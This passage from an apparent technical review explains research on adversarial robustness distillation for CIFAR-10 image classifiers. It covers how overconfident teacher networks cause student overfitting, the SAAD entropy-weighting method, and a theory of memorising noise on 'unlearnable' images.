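| Chen, WideResNet-34-10 | 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.15 | 0.0059 |
| Rebuffi, WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.20 | 0.0267 |
| Bartoldson, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 44.07% | 5.44 | 0.0834 |
| Gowal, WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% | 41.08% | 7.01 | 0.3058 |

The smallest network in the table produced the worst student, while a much larger one was a good teacher. The most robust teacher, the RobustBench leader from Bartoldson's group, produced a student that did worse than TRADES without a teacher (46.46%).

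The last column measures how much the student's answers under attack depend on its training sample. Lee and Chung split the average loss under attack into unavoidable noise, a bias and the adversarial variance

E[KL(ȳ ‖ ŷ)],

where ŷ is one student's output under attack and ȳ is a geometric average of the outputs of students trained on different samples. The variance is zero if all the students respond to attacks in the same way.

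The two poor teachers were much more confident than the others about images altered to fool the student. Lee and Chung argue that confident labels lose the moderating effect of soft labels, which increases the variance and leads to overfitting. To test this, they mixed growing amounts of the correct hard label into the Rebuffi teacher's outputs, and the student's adversarial variance rose steadily. This is better evidence than the comparison between teachers, because the teacher network stayed the same and only its labels became more confident.

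They link this confidence to poor transfer from student to teacher. If δ_S is the student's worst-case change to an image and δ_T is the teacher's, they call an image transferable when

KL(T(x + δ_S) ‖ T(x)) ≥ KL(T(x + δ_S) ‖ T(x + δ_T)).

A training image counts as transferable if the attack made against the student leaves the teacher's output at least as close to its output under the worst attack on the teacher as to its output on the original image. By this test, 98.1% of training images were transferable for the Chen teacher and only 19.9% for the Bartoldson teacher.

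Checking this condition during training would require attacking the large teacher on every image. Lee and Chung's method, sample-wise adaptive adversarial distillation (SAAD), instead weights each image's loss by the entropy of the teacher's output on the student's adversarial example. If the teacher gives one of ten classes 99% and splits the rest equally among the others, the weight is 0.08. If the teacher gives one class 60% and another 40%, the weight is 0.67, so that image's loss counts about nine times as much.

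The next table gives AutoAttack results for ResNet-18 students. IGDM is an earlier method that also passes on information about the teacher's gradients, and SAAD adds its weights to IGDM. The Chen teacher here is the larger WideResNet-34-20.

| Method | Bartoldson teacher | Chen teacher |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | 41.66% | 48.78% |
| RSLAD | 44.42% | 50.58% |
| IGDM | 44.94% | 52.55% |
| SAAD | 50.34% | 52.69% |

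With the Bartoldson teacher, the weights added 5.4 points. Compared with the RSLAD baseline, SAAD reduced overfitting from 5.44 points to 0.93 and adversarial variance from 0.0834 to 0.0385. Masked gradients are unlikely to explain these gains, because attacks that use no gradients were weaker than AutoAttack on a SAAD student of the Gowal teacher. But with the Chen teacher, the weights made almost no difference, and IGDM without the weights did better with that teacher than SAAD did with the more robust Bartoldson teacher. Choosing a suitable teacher therefore worked at least as well as using the weights to correct for an unsuitable one.

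### Images the student cannot learn

In 2026, Lee and Chung proposed more specifically that confident labels do harm because some training images depend on robust features that the student cannot represent. They trained 60 networks of each design, using six training methods and ten random seeds, and stopped each at its most robust epoch. All 60 ResNet-18 networks misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images under attack. The number was 8,979 for MobileNetV2 and 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10. Larger networks can learn many of the images that smaller ones cannot, so the images are not simply mislabelled.

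Their theory represents this with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. An image consists of several patches, one of which carries a signal while the rest contain Gaussian noise. In a learnable image the signal is αyu, and in an unlearnable one it is αyv, where u and v are perpendicular directions and α is the signal's strength. The student is a two-layer network with filters wᵣ and the output

f(X) = Σᵣ Σₚ (wᵣ·xₚ)³,

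summed over all filters r and patches p. Every filter must stay perpendicular to v, so an unlearnable image gives the student nothing to work with except noise.

Both teachers in the theory are robust, and both give confident, correct labels to learnable images. On unlearnable images, the good teacher cannot detect v either and gives each class a probability of 50%, while the bad teacher detects v and is confident.

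To see why this matters, let q be the teacher's probability for the correct class and s the student's. The student's loss changes with its score for the correct class at the rate

s − q.

On an unlearnable image, s starts near 0.5. With the good teacher, the rate is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the image doesn't change the student. With the bad teacher, the rate is about 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so training keeps pushing the score up, which it can do only by aligning a filter with the noise in that particular image. Because the output cubes each response, a filter that has begun to respond to the noise learns it faster and faster.

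Lee and Chung proved that, with high probability, the student learns the useful direction u from either teacher, but the outcomes then diverge:

- With the good teacher, the student's responses to noise stay as small as they were at the start, and its error under attack on new learnable images approaches zero.
- With the bad teacher, the student memorises the noise in at least one unlearnable image, and its error under attack is at least about one half. An attacker can add the memorised pattern to a new image and overwhelm the real signal.

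Adversarial training on hard labels has the same two outcomes, depending on whether the data contain unlearnable images. A few such images are enough to change the outcome, since in the theorem their number grows at most logarithmically with the input dimension. The mechanism resembles the memorisation of label noise that Sanyal's group studied, although here every label is correct.

The theorem assumes that the student cannot detect v. It also assumes that the attack during training can alter only the signal patch, while the attack at test time can alter every patch. Lee and Chung argue that a failure in this simplified setting must come from the teacher's labels. But full adversarial training would also attack the noise patches, which might discourage the student from memorising them. The guarantee for the good teacher holds only for a limited training time, though that time is longer than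 the bad teacher's student needs to memorise noise.

Experiments on real images agree with the theory. Lee and Chung built CIFAR-10 training sets in which unlearnable images replaced up to 20% of the learnable ones. As the share of unlearnable images rose, ResNet-18 overfitted more with hard labels and with the Gowal teacher, but its robust accuracy on test images stayed stable with the Chen teacher. With the Chen teacher, it never fitted all of its training images under attack, as we would expect if it did not fit the unlearnable ones.

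They then tested whether a teacher's uncertainty on such images predicts how robust its students are. To avoid training 60 networks, they used the images that a single adversarially trained network misclassified at its most robust point. Across a range of published teachers, those with higher average entropy on these images tended to have more robust students, while the teacher's own AutoAttack score correlated negatively with the student's. The table compares two teachers. An entropy of zero means complete certainty, and the maximum for ten classes is 2.30.

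| Distillation method | Student, teacher entropy 0.059 | Student, teacher entropy 1.882 |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.07% | 49.62% |
| RSLAD | 38.40% | 49.86% |
| IGDM | 43.91% | 52.73% |
| Average of five methods | 40.68% | 50.59% |

The choice of teacher changed the average AutoAttack score by almost ten points, while the choice among the five methods changed it by about five. Student robustness fell from its peak by an average of 7.23 points with the confident teacher and 0.53 points with the uncertain one. These two teachers also differ in architecture and training, so the comparison alone cannot show that entropy caused the gap. The 2025 experiment that mixed hard labels into one teacher's outputs gives more direct evidence about confidence, but it raised the labels' confidence on all images, not just the unlearnable ones.

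The theory also suggests why SAAD works with confident teachers. An unlearnable image with a confident label gets a weight near zero, which removes most of the pressure to memorise its noise. SAAD also reduces the weight of learnable images with confident labels, so it discards useful training signal. A more selective method would soften the teacher's labels only on images the student cannot learn.
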